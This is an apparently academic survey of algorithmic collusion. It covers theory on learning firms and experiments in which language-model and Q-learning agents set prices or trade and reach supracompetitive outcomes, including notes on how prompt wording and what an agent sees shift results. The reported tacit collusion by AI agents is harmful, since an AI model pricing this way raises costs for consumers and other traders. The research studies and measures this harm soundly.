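Wang and Wu's Theorem 2 states that longer recall never reduces the lowest transformed value in a stochastically stable state if the learning settings stay the same. A firm that remembers three periods can ignore the oldest and behave as if it remembered two. Every consistent state under shorter recall therefore has a copy under longer recall, which may also add better states. The theorem does not guarantee higher profits, and it applies to the profits firms expect. Actual profits might fall a little because beliefs can be slightly wrong.

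The duopoly shows how recall can make collusion possible. Suppose each firm produces 3 unless one of the last few observations shows a departure from this scheme, in which case each produces 4. A firm that cheats gains 2 immediately and then loses 2 in each period of punishment. As in Slantchev's version of the prisoner's dilemma, one period of punishment never deters cheating, and two periods deter it only when δ is at least about 0.62.

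Wang and Wu use a scheme of this kind to prove Theorem 3. If recall is long enough, the firms are patient enough and monitoring is accurate enough, then there are learning settings for which every stochastically stable state is collusive. They measure collusion with the index

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{lowest average profit} - u^N}{u^C - u^N}.$$

Here u^N is the lowest profit any firm earns in the one-period equilibrium, and u^C is the highest possible joint profit divided by the number of firms. In the duopoly these are 16 and 18, so the index would be one half if each firm earned 17 on average. If identical firms can maximise joint profit by all producing the same amount, the index can come arbitrarily close to 1.

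A positive index is weaker evidence of collusion when the firms are unequal. If two firms' competitive profits were 10 and 20 and each instead earned 14, the index would be positive even though their joint profit had fallen from 30 to 28.

The punishment in Wang and Wu's scheme ends after a fixed number of periods, so a firm's mistake need not end collusion permanently. Jindani considers players who, apart from rare random mistakes, cooperate only if both cooperated in the previous round. One mistake ends their cooperation, which resumes only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, so they spend nearly all their time in mutual defection. Jindani's learning rule therefore selects strategies that return to cooperation after a mistake.

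### How closely real firms fit the assumptions

Patience is probably the easiest condition to meet, because a firm that changes its output every day discounts the next day's profit very little. It might still act impatiently if it expected to leave the market soon.

The more restrictive assumption is that every firm observes each rival's output, with errors usually smaller than half the gap between permitted outputs. In many markets, firms see the price but not how much each rival produced, so they can't easily tell cheating from a fall in demand. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, found that what algorithms observe is important to whether they learn the competitive equilibrium of a repeated Cournot game.

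Wang and Wu's firms don't need to know their rivals' payoffs or beliefs, but they must know how output affects the price to calculate their best responses. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* says that in practice competitors lack information about the demand model and each other's costs, and that changes in supply and demand would force them to recalculate their equilibrium strategies. A change halfway through an epoch would also make earlier observations a poor guide to later ones.

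The firms must also start and end their epochs together. Within each epoch they repeatedly restart the game from an empty history, because they need many observations of each history shorter than L, and these histories occur only at the beginning. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method requires both this coordination and information about the market, and that it becomes hard to scale as recall grows. Independent firms would struggle to keep to a common schedule without communicating, although a shared software supplier could impose one.

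We know less about whether deployed software explores in the way the theorem requires. Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration on a fixed schedule, whatever their sellers earned, and the study of German petrol stations had no data on how the stations' software learned. The people who manage the software may come closest to exploring in this way. A manager who leaves a profitable program alone and replaces an unprofitable one creates a disturbance that depends on profit, even if the program explores at a constant rate. That makes Wang and Wu's mechanism plausible for firms as a whole, but testing it would require records of how often firms change their software at different profit levels.

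### How long until the firms collude?

The theorems don't establish how soon collusion begins. Wang and Wu prove that a long enough epoch always exists and give a formula for a sufficient length, but they give no bound on the number of epochs and run no simulations.

Even one epoch can be extremely long. The test has to check beliefs about every history, including what a rival would do after someone cheats. Firms that follow their strategies almost perfectly rarely produce such histories. In the duopoly with δ = 0.9 and two periods of punishment, one of the colluding firms would overproduce about once in 400 trillion periods, even under the most error-prone settings that the proof of Theorem 3 allows. That is once in 13 million years if the firms chose their output every second, and an epoch has to be long enough to contain many such mistakes. These settings are sufficient for the proof but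 may not be necessary for collusion, so a practical version might need far less time.

The number of epochs depends partly on the exploration rule. Suppose the transformed value in the duopoly is discounted profit divided by 20, which gives 8 under competition and 9 under collusion. With ξ = 0.1, a competing firm whose belief passes the test explores about once in 100 million tests and a colluding firm once in a billion. If these were the only two states, the firms would collude about 91% of the time. Lowering ξ to 0.01 raises that share to 99%, but a competing firm would explore once in 10¹⁶ tests. A steeper transformation could avoid this delay. In the second row of the two-state table, competition lasts only ten epochs on average.

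After leaving competition, the firms still have to find beliefs that match each other's strategies. With two periods of recall and no monitoring errors, the duopoly has 2,451 possible histories. Even if a firm considered only probabilities in steps of one tenth, the number of possible beliefs would have more than 9,500 digits. The theorem allows firms to draw plausible beliefs more often than others, which could shorten the search greatly, but it does not specify how.

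Behaviour on shorter timescales can differ from the long-run prediction. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two simulated firms vary their prices independently and at random, and their average payoff eventually converges to the competitive one. Before that, both firms repeatedly raise their prices to collusive levels at almost the same time, which increases their profits.

*From Imitation to Collusion* reports a 1,200-period Cournot experiment with human players. The participants did not know how output determined profit, but after every period they saw what each firm had produced and earned. Their markets became highly competitive within 50 periods, but output began to fall after about 100 periods and eventually reached clearly collusive levels. Results from the first 50 periods alone would have suggested that people in this game learn to compete.

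## Language models that set prices: small changes in instructions and partners

The Q-learning sellers described earlier started with no information about markets and could need a million periods to settle. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, so it can set a plausible price in the first period. Its user gives it instructions in ordinary sentences, and both their wording and the choice of model can affect which outcome a market reaches.

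Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues built, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In each of the 300 periods of a run, an agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. GPT-4 has no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote down its plans and insights, which the program passed back to it in the next period. The agents were not told the demand formula or that their rival was a computer, and they could communicate only through prices.

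The researchers compared two instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. P1 added that the agent should "not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

In 21 runs with each instruction, collected in December 2023 and January 2024, prices ended above the competitive level. P2 pairs averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, with a profit gain of about 55% on the scale used for the Q-learning sellers. P1 pairs charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit. The remark about undercutting gave the P2 agents no new information, since P1 agents consistently answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells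 more.

A similar remark had a large effect in first-price auctions between two GPT-4 bidders. Bidders earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

Other changes in wording had little effect. In spring 2025, Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable, which should make collusion harder if it makes them less patient. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as under P2. But Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* reports that wording about efficiency can speed up tacit collusion, so a firm might encourage collusion without mentioning competitors.

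Newer models do not all behave like GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79 and the profit gain was 43%. The consultancy Keystone ran pairs of GPT-4o and o3-mini agents in the same kind of market for 3,000 periods, and the agents eventually lowered their prices to compete. Keystone did only eight runs per model, but each was ten times as long as the GPT-4 runs, so some of the high prices in shorter experiments may be temporary.

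### Price wars in the agents' notes

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, 239 of which mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and 60% came from P1 agents. These counts alone do not show that concern about price wars affected prices, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

Fish and colleagues therefore reset the runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. Over 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both effects, because they go in opposite directions, so the experiment is good evidence that the notes influence prices. However, the immediate effect of one note about avoiding a price war accounts for less than a fifth of the gap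 between the average P2 price and the competitive price.

### Four models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) tested what happens when sellers use models from different companies. It used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods. Either all four used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different one. This gave 11 combinations, and each was run 20 times.

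With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. When all four used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. The GPT figure was negative because the sellers' average price, 2.62, was so high that many buyers bought nothing.

The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

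| Models in the market | Average of single-model markets | Profit gain when mixed | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 76% | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 48% | 73% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 52% | 33% | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 29% | 35% | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 32% | −4% | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 4% | −11% | 2 |
| All four | 40% | 2% | 5 |

Gemini tended to keep its partners' prices high. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before most sellers stopped adjusting them, and markets with Gemini, which started higher, usually stopped higher too. Claude sellers paired with DeepSeek started lower, and DeepSeek's frequent early price cuts pulled their prices down further. Almost no market with two GPT sellers settled, because they kept adjusting their prices and the others kept responding.

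The sellers that kept prices high earned less than some of their rivals. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where followers benefit from a high price that the leader maintains. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired agents with different instructions. The P1 agent charged more, and the P2 agent earned more.

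The evidence for individual mixtures is weaker than it looks in the table. After correction for testing seven mixtures, only the market with all four models differed significantly from its single-model average, and only on one of the two tests used. In the Gemini and GPT market, the average profit gain was 5% in the ten runs on the first day and 65% in the ten runs with identical settings on the next day.

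### Changing what an agent sees

A firm can also change the outcome without changing the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of connecting a language model to a market where the cheapest seller wins every buyer. In the first, the model set a price every period and saw the full price history, including its rival's prices. In the second, it chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods and saw only a summary of its own results. When both sellers used the first set-up, prices stayed high and consumers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. When both used the second, prices fell close to cost and consumers kept 95%.

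The researchers changed one feature at a time in a market like that of Fish and colleagues to find out which difference mattered. Letting the model choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Making both of these changes reduced the excess further.

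These effects depend on the partner. In two single runs with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent that saw the full history competed with one that saw a summary. When the second agent could also see its rival's price, the market price ended near the ceiling of 0.36. When it could not, the price averaged 0.26, still far above the competitive range. Hiding the rival's price weakened collusion but did not end it, because the second agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

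### More sellers, and a misleading benchmark

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several other differences between sellers, mainly using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Two patient sellers, whose instructions gave a discount factor of 0.95, charged an average price of 1.80. When one was not shown its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58. When one was replaced with a smaller version of the same model, the average was 1.78, but prices took more than twice as long to settle.

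They also increased the number of sellers and concluded that five could not sustain collusion, because their prices never converged within 1,000 periods. They estimated that the five sellers' prices were only 3% above the competitive level, but they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns below are based on the correct competitive price for each market, calculated with the same demand formula and assuming that its other parameters stayed the same.

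| Sellers | Price | Reported excess | Competitive price for that number | Excess over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers priced as far above the competitive level as two did. The price shown for five sellers is the lowest of the five in the last period, so all five charged well above the competitive level. Adding sellers did eventually lower prices, but five sellers were not enough to make the market competitive.

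### When people or other algorithms are in the market

Keppo and colleagues' pairs also failed to settle when a Q-learning seller, already trained against another Q-learning seller, replaced one of the language models. The lower of the two prices ended at 1.51 on average if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. The language model tried to hold its price steady, but the Q-learning seller kept changing its own price and undercutting it.

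Language models can also earn more than a partner that learns more slowly. Over 2,000 periods, the summary-based agent of Bichler and colleagues earned 71–72% of total profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. But a faster algorithm that used the rival's prices earned 71% against the agent with the full price history.

Most laboratory experiments have paired people with self-learning pricing algorithms, not language models, and their results vary. Werner (2025) found that prices in two-firm markets stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. In three-firm markets, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, people could hand pricing to a collusive algorithm or override its recommendations, and prices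 were lower than when people set them alone. An algorithm that colludes with copies of itself may therefore not collude when people decide whether to follow it.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, explain mathematically why one person might disrupt collusion. They assume that N sellers without costs use software whose strategies form an equilibrium, and that the cheapest wins each sale. One seller, earning no more than the median, then switches to manual pricing with low regret, so that it earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. Such a seller captures a substantial share of whatever the market yields, however many rivals it has. In equilibrium, it could not have gained by switching, and with many sellers it was earning little before. The market must therefore yield little after the switch. As a fraction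 of the highest possible price, the average market price is at most about

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

This limit is 85% with two sellers and 33% with ten, so one human seller may make little difference in a small market. If the software can detect which sellers have switched to manual pricing and adapt, high prices can persist in markets of any size. The result also requires the software's strategies to be in equilibrium or to be at least as profitable as manual pricing, which nobody has established for the language models in these experiments.

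### Do outcomes change gradually?

The wording, the model and the partner can all change the selection rule while payoffs stay the same. In Lee's markets with four DeepSeek sellers, ten of the 20 runs ended near the competitive profit and five near the monopoly profit. When Gemini replaced two of those sellers, one run ended near the competitive profit and 14 near the monopoly profit. By this rough measure, changing the partners moved 45 percentage points of probability from near-competitive to near-monopoly outcomes. A forecaster who assumed that the selection rule stays the same whenever the equilibria do would have predicted no change. These are categories of observed outcomes, and Lee did not test whether they are equilibria.

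Abrupt changes in individual runs can look gradual in the average. The average profit gain in the DeepSeek markets was 24%, but half of the runs ended near the competitive price and half between 1.60 and 2.20. A small change in a market's composition may shift the average slightly because a few runs end at a very different price while the others barely change.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with GPT-5-mini, so readers can check whether results for one model predict those for another. The table gives average prices.

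| Two sellers | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one concerned only with immediate profit | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both concerned only with immediate profit | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient and told to avoid collusion | not tested | 1.04 |

For DeepSeek, the mixed pair's price was close to 1.64, the midpoint between the prices of the two matching pairs. For GPT-5-mini, the midpoint is 1.68, but the mixed pair charged 2.00. Telling patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price from above the monopoly level to 1.05, which is well below the competitive price of 1.47 and close to the unit cost of 1. Either seller could then have more than tripled its immediate profit by raising only its own price to about 1.33, so a list of equilibria would not have included this outcome.

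Keppo and colleagues derived predictions from a repeated-game model and tested them. The game model implied that differences in patience or access to data would weaken collusion. Prices fell in both cases with both language models, though the game model did not predict by how much. In the game model, a seller that cares only about immediate profit always undercuts, so the mixed pair should have ended at the competitive price of 1.47, well below the 1.62 and 2.00 observed. Lee expected markets with different language models to be less collusive and less likely to settle than single-model markets, but neither was true in general.

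Bichler and colleagues produced the most precise forecasts with a simple substitute for the summary-based agent. The substitute tends to choose prices that were recently profitable, avoids prices above those it has been charging, and mostly repeats its past behaviour. They fitted it to some runs and predicted the final price in the others with an average error of 0.02, or about one and a half steps on their price grid. But both sets of runs used the same opponents and market and differed only in their random draws, so the test does not show whether the substitute would work with a new model, instruction or partner.

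### Punishment or shared habits?

The GPT-4 agents' prices showed some signs of retaliation. In P1 runs, when a rival's price was 0.10 below its usual level, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. If the rival kept its price 0.10 lower permanently, the agent's price would eventually fall by about 0.02, which is too little to deter undercutting. Under the demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would earn almost 9% more if its rival stayed at 1.80, and almost 6% more if the rival fell to 1.78. The agents might respond more strongly to a deep cut than to the ordinary price changes behind these averages. The experiment by Fish and colleagues cannot show whether they would, because it changed the agents' notes instead of forcing a price cut.

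In Lee's study, Gemini and Claude retaliated against about half of new undercuts in periods 2 to 30 by lowering their own prices. After period 30, they did so only about a fifth of the time, which let DeepSeek stay slightly cheaper and keep the extra profit.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned about 0.03 per period, less than the competitive profit of 0.08. A seller would therefore have earned more by undercutting, even if its rivals had responded by competing forever, so the usual threat of a return to competition cannot explain why none did. A better explanation is that the sellers shared a tendency to choose 3.00. All 220 Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment opened at exactly that price, even though the model's output is partly random.

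Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, represent such a habit as an internal bias towards recommending high prices in a language model that two sellers both use. Shared habits could also explain why the larger and smaller DeepSeek models, which belong to the same family, colluded so easily. These habits complicate experiments on whether collusion survives a change of partner. In an October 2026 pilot for *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) put GPT-6-Luna in the market of Fish and colleagues, but could not distinguish lasting collusion from inertia because new agents had no competitive behaviour to return to.

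High opening prices do not fully explain tacit collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gave each agent a first round of prices within $0.05 of the competitive level. The agents still showed tacit collusion, and adding random noise did not reduce it.

Prices can also stay above the competitive level without a threat. In the mixed pairs of Keppo and colleagues, one seller is patient and the other cares only about immediate profit, so fear of future punishment should not restrain the second seller. But if the patient seller holds its price at 1.65, the other earns the most by charging about 1.55, which is still above the competitive price of 1.47. One seller can therefore raise both prices by refusing to lower its own.

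Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that their sellers may have had profitable ways to deviate, and propose testing whether a seller would earn more by switching strategies while its rivals keep responding as usual. This test is harder with language models than with Q-learning sellers, because a language model has no table of responses to every past price. Researchers could still reset a run, as Fish and colleagues did, and try many strategies against the same agent. Finding a more profitable strategy would prove that the high prices were not an equilibrium, but a search that found none might have missed one.

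## Trading agents in a simulated financial market: two routes to the same profits

In most of the pricing experiments, sellers could see what their rivals charged. A trader in a financial market sees the market price but not the orders behind it, so it is harder to tell whether a rival has stopped cooperating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning agents can collude under these conditions. They found that agents can collude by punishing each other, and can earn equally high profits through a shared error in learning.

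### How the market works

The simulated market extends a standard model by Kyle (1985). In each period, traders exchange a new asset that pays its value v at the end of the period, such as an option about to expire. The value has a known average v̄ of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each period has four steps.

1. Each speculator learns v and places an order, buying if v is above average and selling if it is below.
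2. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash, add a random order with standard deviation σ.
3. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of trades, sees only the total of these orders, y, and sets a price p.
4. Other investors, who ignore news about v, buy ξ units for every unit by which the price is below v̄, or sell as many if it is above. Their order is z = −ξ(p − v̄).

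A speculator that bought x units earns (v − p)x. The market maker dislikes both holding inventory and setting an inaccurate price, and chooses p to minimise the expected value of

$$(y+z)^2 + \theta\,(p-v)^2.$$

In the main simulations, ξ is 500 and θ is 0.1, so inventory matters far more than accuracy. The price is then approximately v̄ + 0.002y, and large orders move it against the trader who places them.

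Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average, there is no noise, and each of two speculators buys either 125 or 167 units. The table shows the row speculator's profit.

| | Rival buys 125 | Rival buys 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 125 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| Buy 167 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the speculators trade only once, each buys 167, and the price moves two thirds of the way from the average value to the true one. If they maximise joint profit, each buys 125, and the price moves half of the way. Collusion here means trading less aggressively on private information, so that the price reveals less of it.

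Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with two Q-learning agents that remember the last period's price and value. With 15 order sizes, 31 price levels and 10 asset values, each agent had 46,500 estimates to learn. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

### Punishment when prices are informative

When σ is 0.1, noise typically moves the price by 0.0002, while a speculator that buys 167 instead of 125 moves it by 0.083. An agent can therefore tell whether both agents held back by comparing the last price with the last value.

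In this market, the agents closed about 75% of the gap between the one-period equilibrium profit and the cartel profit. A cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more than the equilibrium profit, so the agents earned about 10% more. If both agents always traded at the same reduced intensity, the price would close 58% of the gap to the true value instead of 67%. The pricing error would then be 25% larger, which is a bigger change than the increase in profits.

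To find out what sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to markets where the agents had finished learning. When the order was about 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded aggressively in the next period, to a similar degree in all three cases, and less aggressively in the period after. The agents were following a price-trigger strategy, in which they punished any price movement beyond a threshold, whatever caused it. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, the extra profit fell to zero.

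The agents learned this strategy in stages. While both were still exploring a great deal, large orders looked profitable. Once both mostly placed large orders, profits fell, and the agents lowered their estimates for those orders. Through occasional exploration, they then found that small orders did better after a moderate price movement. Small orders kept price movements moderate, which reinforced the pattern. Large orders remained the best choice after a strong price movement.

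The researchers found that no small deviation was profitable but acknowledge that the strategies don't meet every requirement of an equilibrium with credible threats. Tests of small deviations can miss more profitable plans, as happened with the Q-learning sellers.

In a partial replication, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found weaker punishment. They copied markets with trained agents, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour with that in the original market. In a low-noise market like the one above, the rival responded by trading more aggressively, but only by about a quarter of a percent of a normal order. The deviation still gained 1% of one period's profit. The average profit gain was 28%, compared with 75% in the original study. Part of the difference may be due to the Q-learning set-up, which used a learning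 rate of 0.15 instead of 0.01.

### Learning errors when prices are noisy

With σ at 100, noise typically moves the price by 0.2, more than twice the effect of a speculator buying 167 instead of 125. An agent can therefore infer little from the last price about what the other agent did, and both learn to ignore the price. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively, the other did not respond. Each agent still earned about 54 per period, the same as in the low-noise market.

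The researchers attribute this to over-pruning, in which agents give up on aggressive orders too early. In the example above, buying 167 instead of 125 against a rival that buys 125 raises average profit by 6.9. But noise typically moves profit by 25 on an order of 125 and by 33 on an order of 167, so one period's result is a poor guide to which order is better.

Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck on what the agent learns. After a large loss, the agent lowers its estimate for that order and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so agents are more likely to abandon them by mistake. If both agents do this, both earn more than they would in the one-period equilibrium.

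Tran and Yu provide strong evidence that these profits need no coordination. They used Kyle's original market, without the investors who ignore news, and measured collusion by how much the agents traded, on a scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium and 1 is a cartel. Agents that valued future profit scored 0.86, although their rivals never reacted when an agent was forced to deviate. Agents that gave future profit no weight scored 1.24, trading even less than a cartel would, which the threat of punishment can't explain. Even a single Q-learning agent with no rival traded too little. With synchronous updating, which also revises the estimates for orders not placed, the score fell to −0.10, slightly more competitive than the equilibrium.

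### Which conditions favour each mechanism

The next table shows average profits per period in three markets with different amounts of noise.

| Noise (σ) | Main mechanism | Each speculator | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Punishment | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | Learning errors | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | Learning errors | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The two routes give speculators nearly the same profits, but at different people's expense. In the simulations, punishment dominated when the noise level σ was below about 3, and learning errors dominated when it was above about 20. More noise made punishment less effective and learning errors larger, so profits first fell and then rose. An analyst who had studied only low-noise markets would conclude that noise reduces collusion, and would be badly wrong about a market with σ at 100.

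Punishment also requires many investors who ignore news. When there are few, the market maker focuses on setting an accurate price, and speculators must keep their orders small relative to the noise to avoid revealing what they know. Reducing the noise doesn't help, because the speculators then reduce their orders in proportion. Tran and Yu calculate that, in Kyle's market with two traders, the most profitable deviation from a cartel changes total orders by only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation when the asset's value is one standard deviation from average. That is too little to detect reliably from one period's orders at any noise level. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues found learning errors but no punishment with ξ at 5, whether σ was 0.1 or 100.

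Equilibrium theory alone would not have given these predictions. Dou and colleagues prove that the mistaken beliefs allowed in an experience-based equilibrium can support any amount of trading from the cartel level up to the one-period equilibrium, at every noise level. In low-noise markets with many investors who ignore news, punishment is also possible. Simulations were needed to show that agents in those markets nearly always end up punishing each other.

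Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion because profits are above the competitive level and a speculator could gain in the short run at its rivals' expense by trading more. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that the researchers rule out any agreement or intent. The objection is to the word and does not affect the measured profits. It is more persuasive when the profits come from learning errors, since an agent that also trades too little when alone is not cooperating with anyone.

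### Market makers that stop undercutting too soon

Learning errors can also keep prices high when the agents are dealers instead of speculators. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) simulated two Q-learning market makers that quote prices to a million clients in turn. Each client wants one share, values it at its eventual payoff plus a private amount, and buys at the lower quote if that quote is below the valuation. The market makers don't know the payoff, and the design prevents them from punishing each other.

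Clients are more likely to buy when the share is valuable, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose a share is equally likely to pay 0 or 4, and a client always buys if it will pay 4 but buys only half the time if it will pay 0. Two thirds of the shares sold will then pay 4, so the competitive price is 2.67 instead of 2.

Suppose both market makers charge 3.60, and one tries 3.50. If clients' behaviour stays the same, its average profit per client rises from 0.35 to 0.625. But the result from any one client is noisy. Half the time the market maker sells a share worth 4 and loses 0.50, and a quarter of the time it sells nothing. As prices fall, undercutting becomes less profitable, but the results remain almost as noisy. Cutting the price from 2.90 to 2.80 gains only 0.0125 on average, so a market maker would need several hundred times as many trials to detect the gain as for the first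 cut. In the simulations, the market makers explored less over time and usually settled on the same price, well above the competitive one. Like the memoryless sellers in earlier sections, they had failed to learn the equilibrium.

When the asset's value is more volatile, a client's decision to buy reveals more about the payoff, so both the competitive price and the market makers' quotes rise. But the markup over the competitive price is larger when there is no adverse selection. Colliard and colleagues note that this contradicts the equilibrium prediction, and explain that profits are noisier without adverse selection, which makes learning harder. Greater variation in clients' private valuations increases the markup for the same reason.

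After training, the market makers raised their prices when volatility rose but did not lower them when it fell. Higher volatility made the current price less profitable, so its estimated profit fell below that of a higher price, and the market makers switched to the higher one. Lower volatility made the current price more profitable, so they kept it. A temporary rise in volatility could therefore leave quotes higher for a long time, whereas an equilibrium model would predict that they come back down.

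Adding market makers lowered prices towards the competitive level, although in the standard model two are enough for full competition. Reducing the tick size, the smallest permitted price step, sometimes raised prices, because the market makers had more prices to try and tested each one less often.

Reducing exploration more slowly also made prices more competitive, but neither market maker had a reason to do it. Exploring longer is costly, and undercutting is profitable at first but eventually leads the rival to cut its price too. By contrast, Carissimo and colleagues found that independent designers of pricing software would choose settings that led to nearly competitive prices.

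### What a forecaster would get wrong

A forecaster who saw only the two profits of 54 might say both markets are in the same collusive equilibrium, and would then wrongly predict the effects of several changes. The table is based on simulations by Dou and colleagues, except the last entry, which follows from their finding that agents in noisy markets already ignore past prices.

| Change | Profits sustained by punishment | Profits due to learning errors |
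|---|---|---|
| More noise | Fall | Rise |
| Agents value future profit more | Rise | Hardly change |
| More speculators | Fall, once there are at least four | Fall |
| Agents cannot remember the last price | Fall to the competitive level | Should hardly change |

A regulator who limited the agents' memory might therefore end collusion in a quiet market but achieve nothing in a noisy one. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the agents' memory or complexity could even make their learning errors worse.

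The effect of exploration is harder to predict. More exploration helped the market makers find profitable price cuts, but Dou and colleagues found that profits stayed above the competitive level across a broad range of learning rates and exploration schedules. In very noisy markets, a few extra trials of a large order may only add more misleading results. Synchronous updating corrects learning errors more reliably than extra exploration, but firms can use it only if they know enough about the market.

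### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also put language models in Kyle's market. In the instructions, they described the market in plain words and asked each trader to maximise total profit, without mentioning competition or collusion. They then forced one trader to deviate, as they had with the Q-learning agents.

No trader punished a deviation unless told to. Of 140 tests, two showed a statistically significant response, about as many as expected by chance. The method did detect punishment by models told to punish, provided they could see each other's orders. When these models could see only total orders, they hardly responded, because noise hid most deviations.

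Some pairs still looked collusive. In Kyle's market, the right order size is proportional to the noise, but models that did not reason before answering barely adjusted their orders to it. The table shows the average order per unit of asset value for each of two Qwen3-8B traders.

| Noise (σ) | Qwen3-8B | One-period equilibrium | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

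These traders look extremely competitive in the first market and more restrained than a cartel in the second, although they follow almost the same rule in both. A researcher who tested only the second market might report collusion.

Another model, GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning, traded about half as much as it would have alone, whether it had one rival or two. With one rival, half is a cartel member's share. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly the equilibrium amount.

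Further training did not teach the models to punish in this market either. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained against copies of itself, learned to order a quantity exactly equal to the asset's stated value. This gave cartel-level profits when σ was 2, but the model traded the same amount when it had no rival. In another experiment, each Qwen3-8B trader could send one message per period. The traders used most messages to propose acting together, but they never made a threat or responded to a deviation.

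Language models can also miss the competitive outcome in a double auction, where buyers and sellers trade when their offers match. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested three groups of models in such auctions, which reliably bring human traders close to the competitive price. None of the groups fully converged to that price, and in every round their prices varied more than human traders' prices. High prices in these auctions are therefore weak evidence of collusion unless researchers know how the same models behave when they are not colluding.

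### How much applies to live markets

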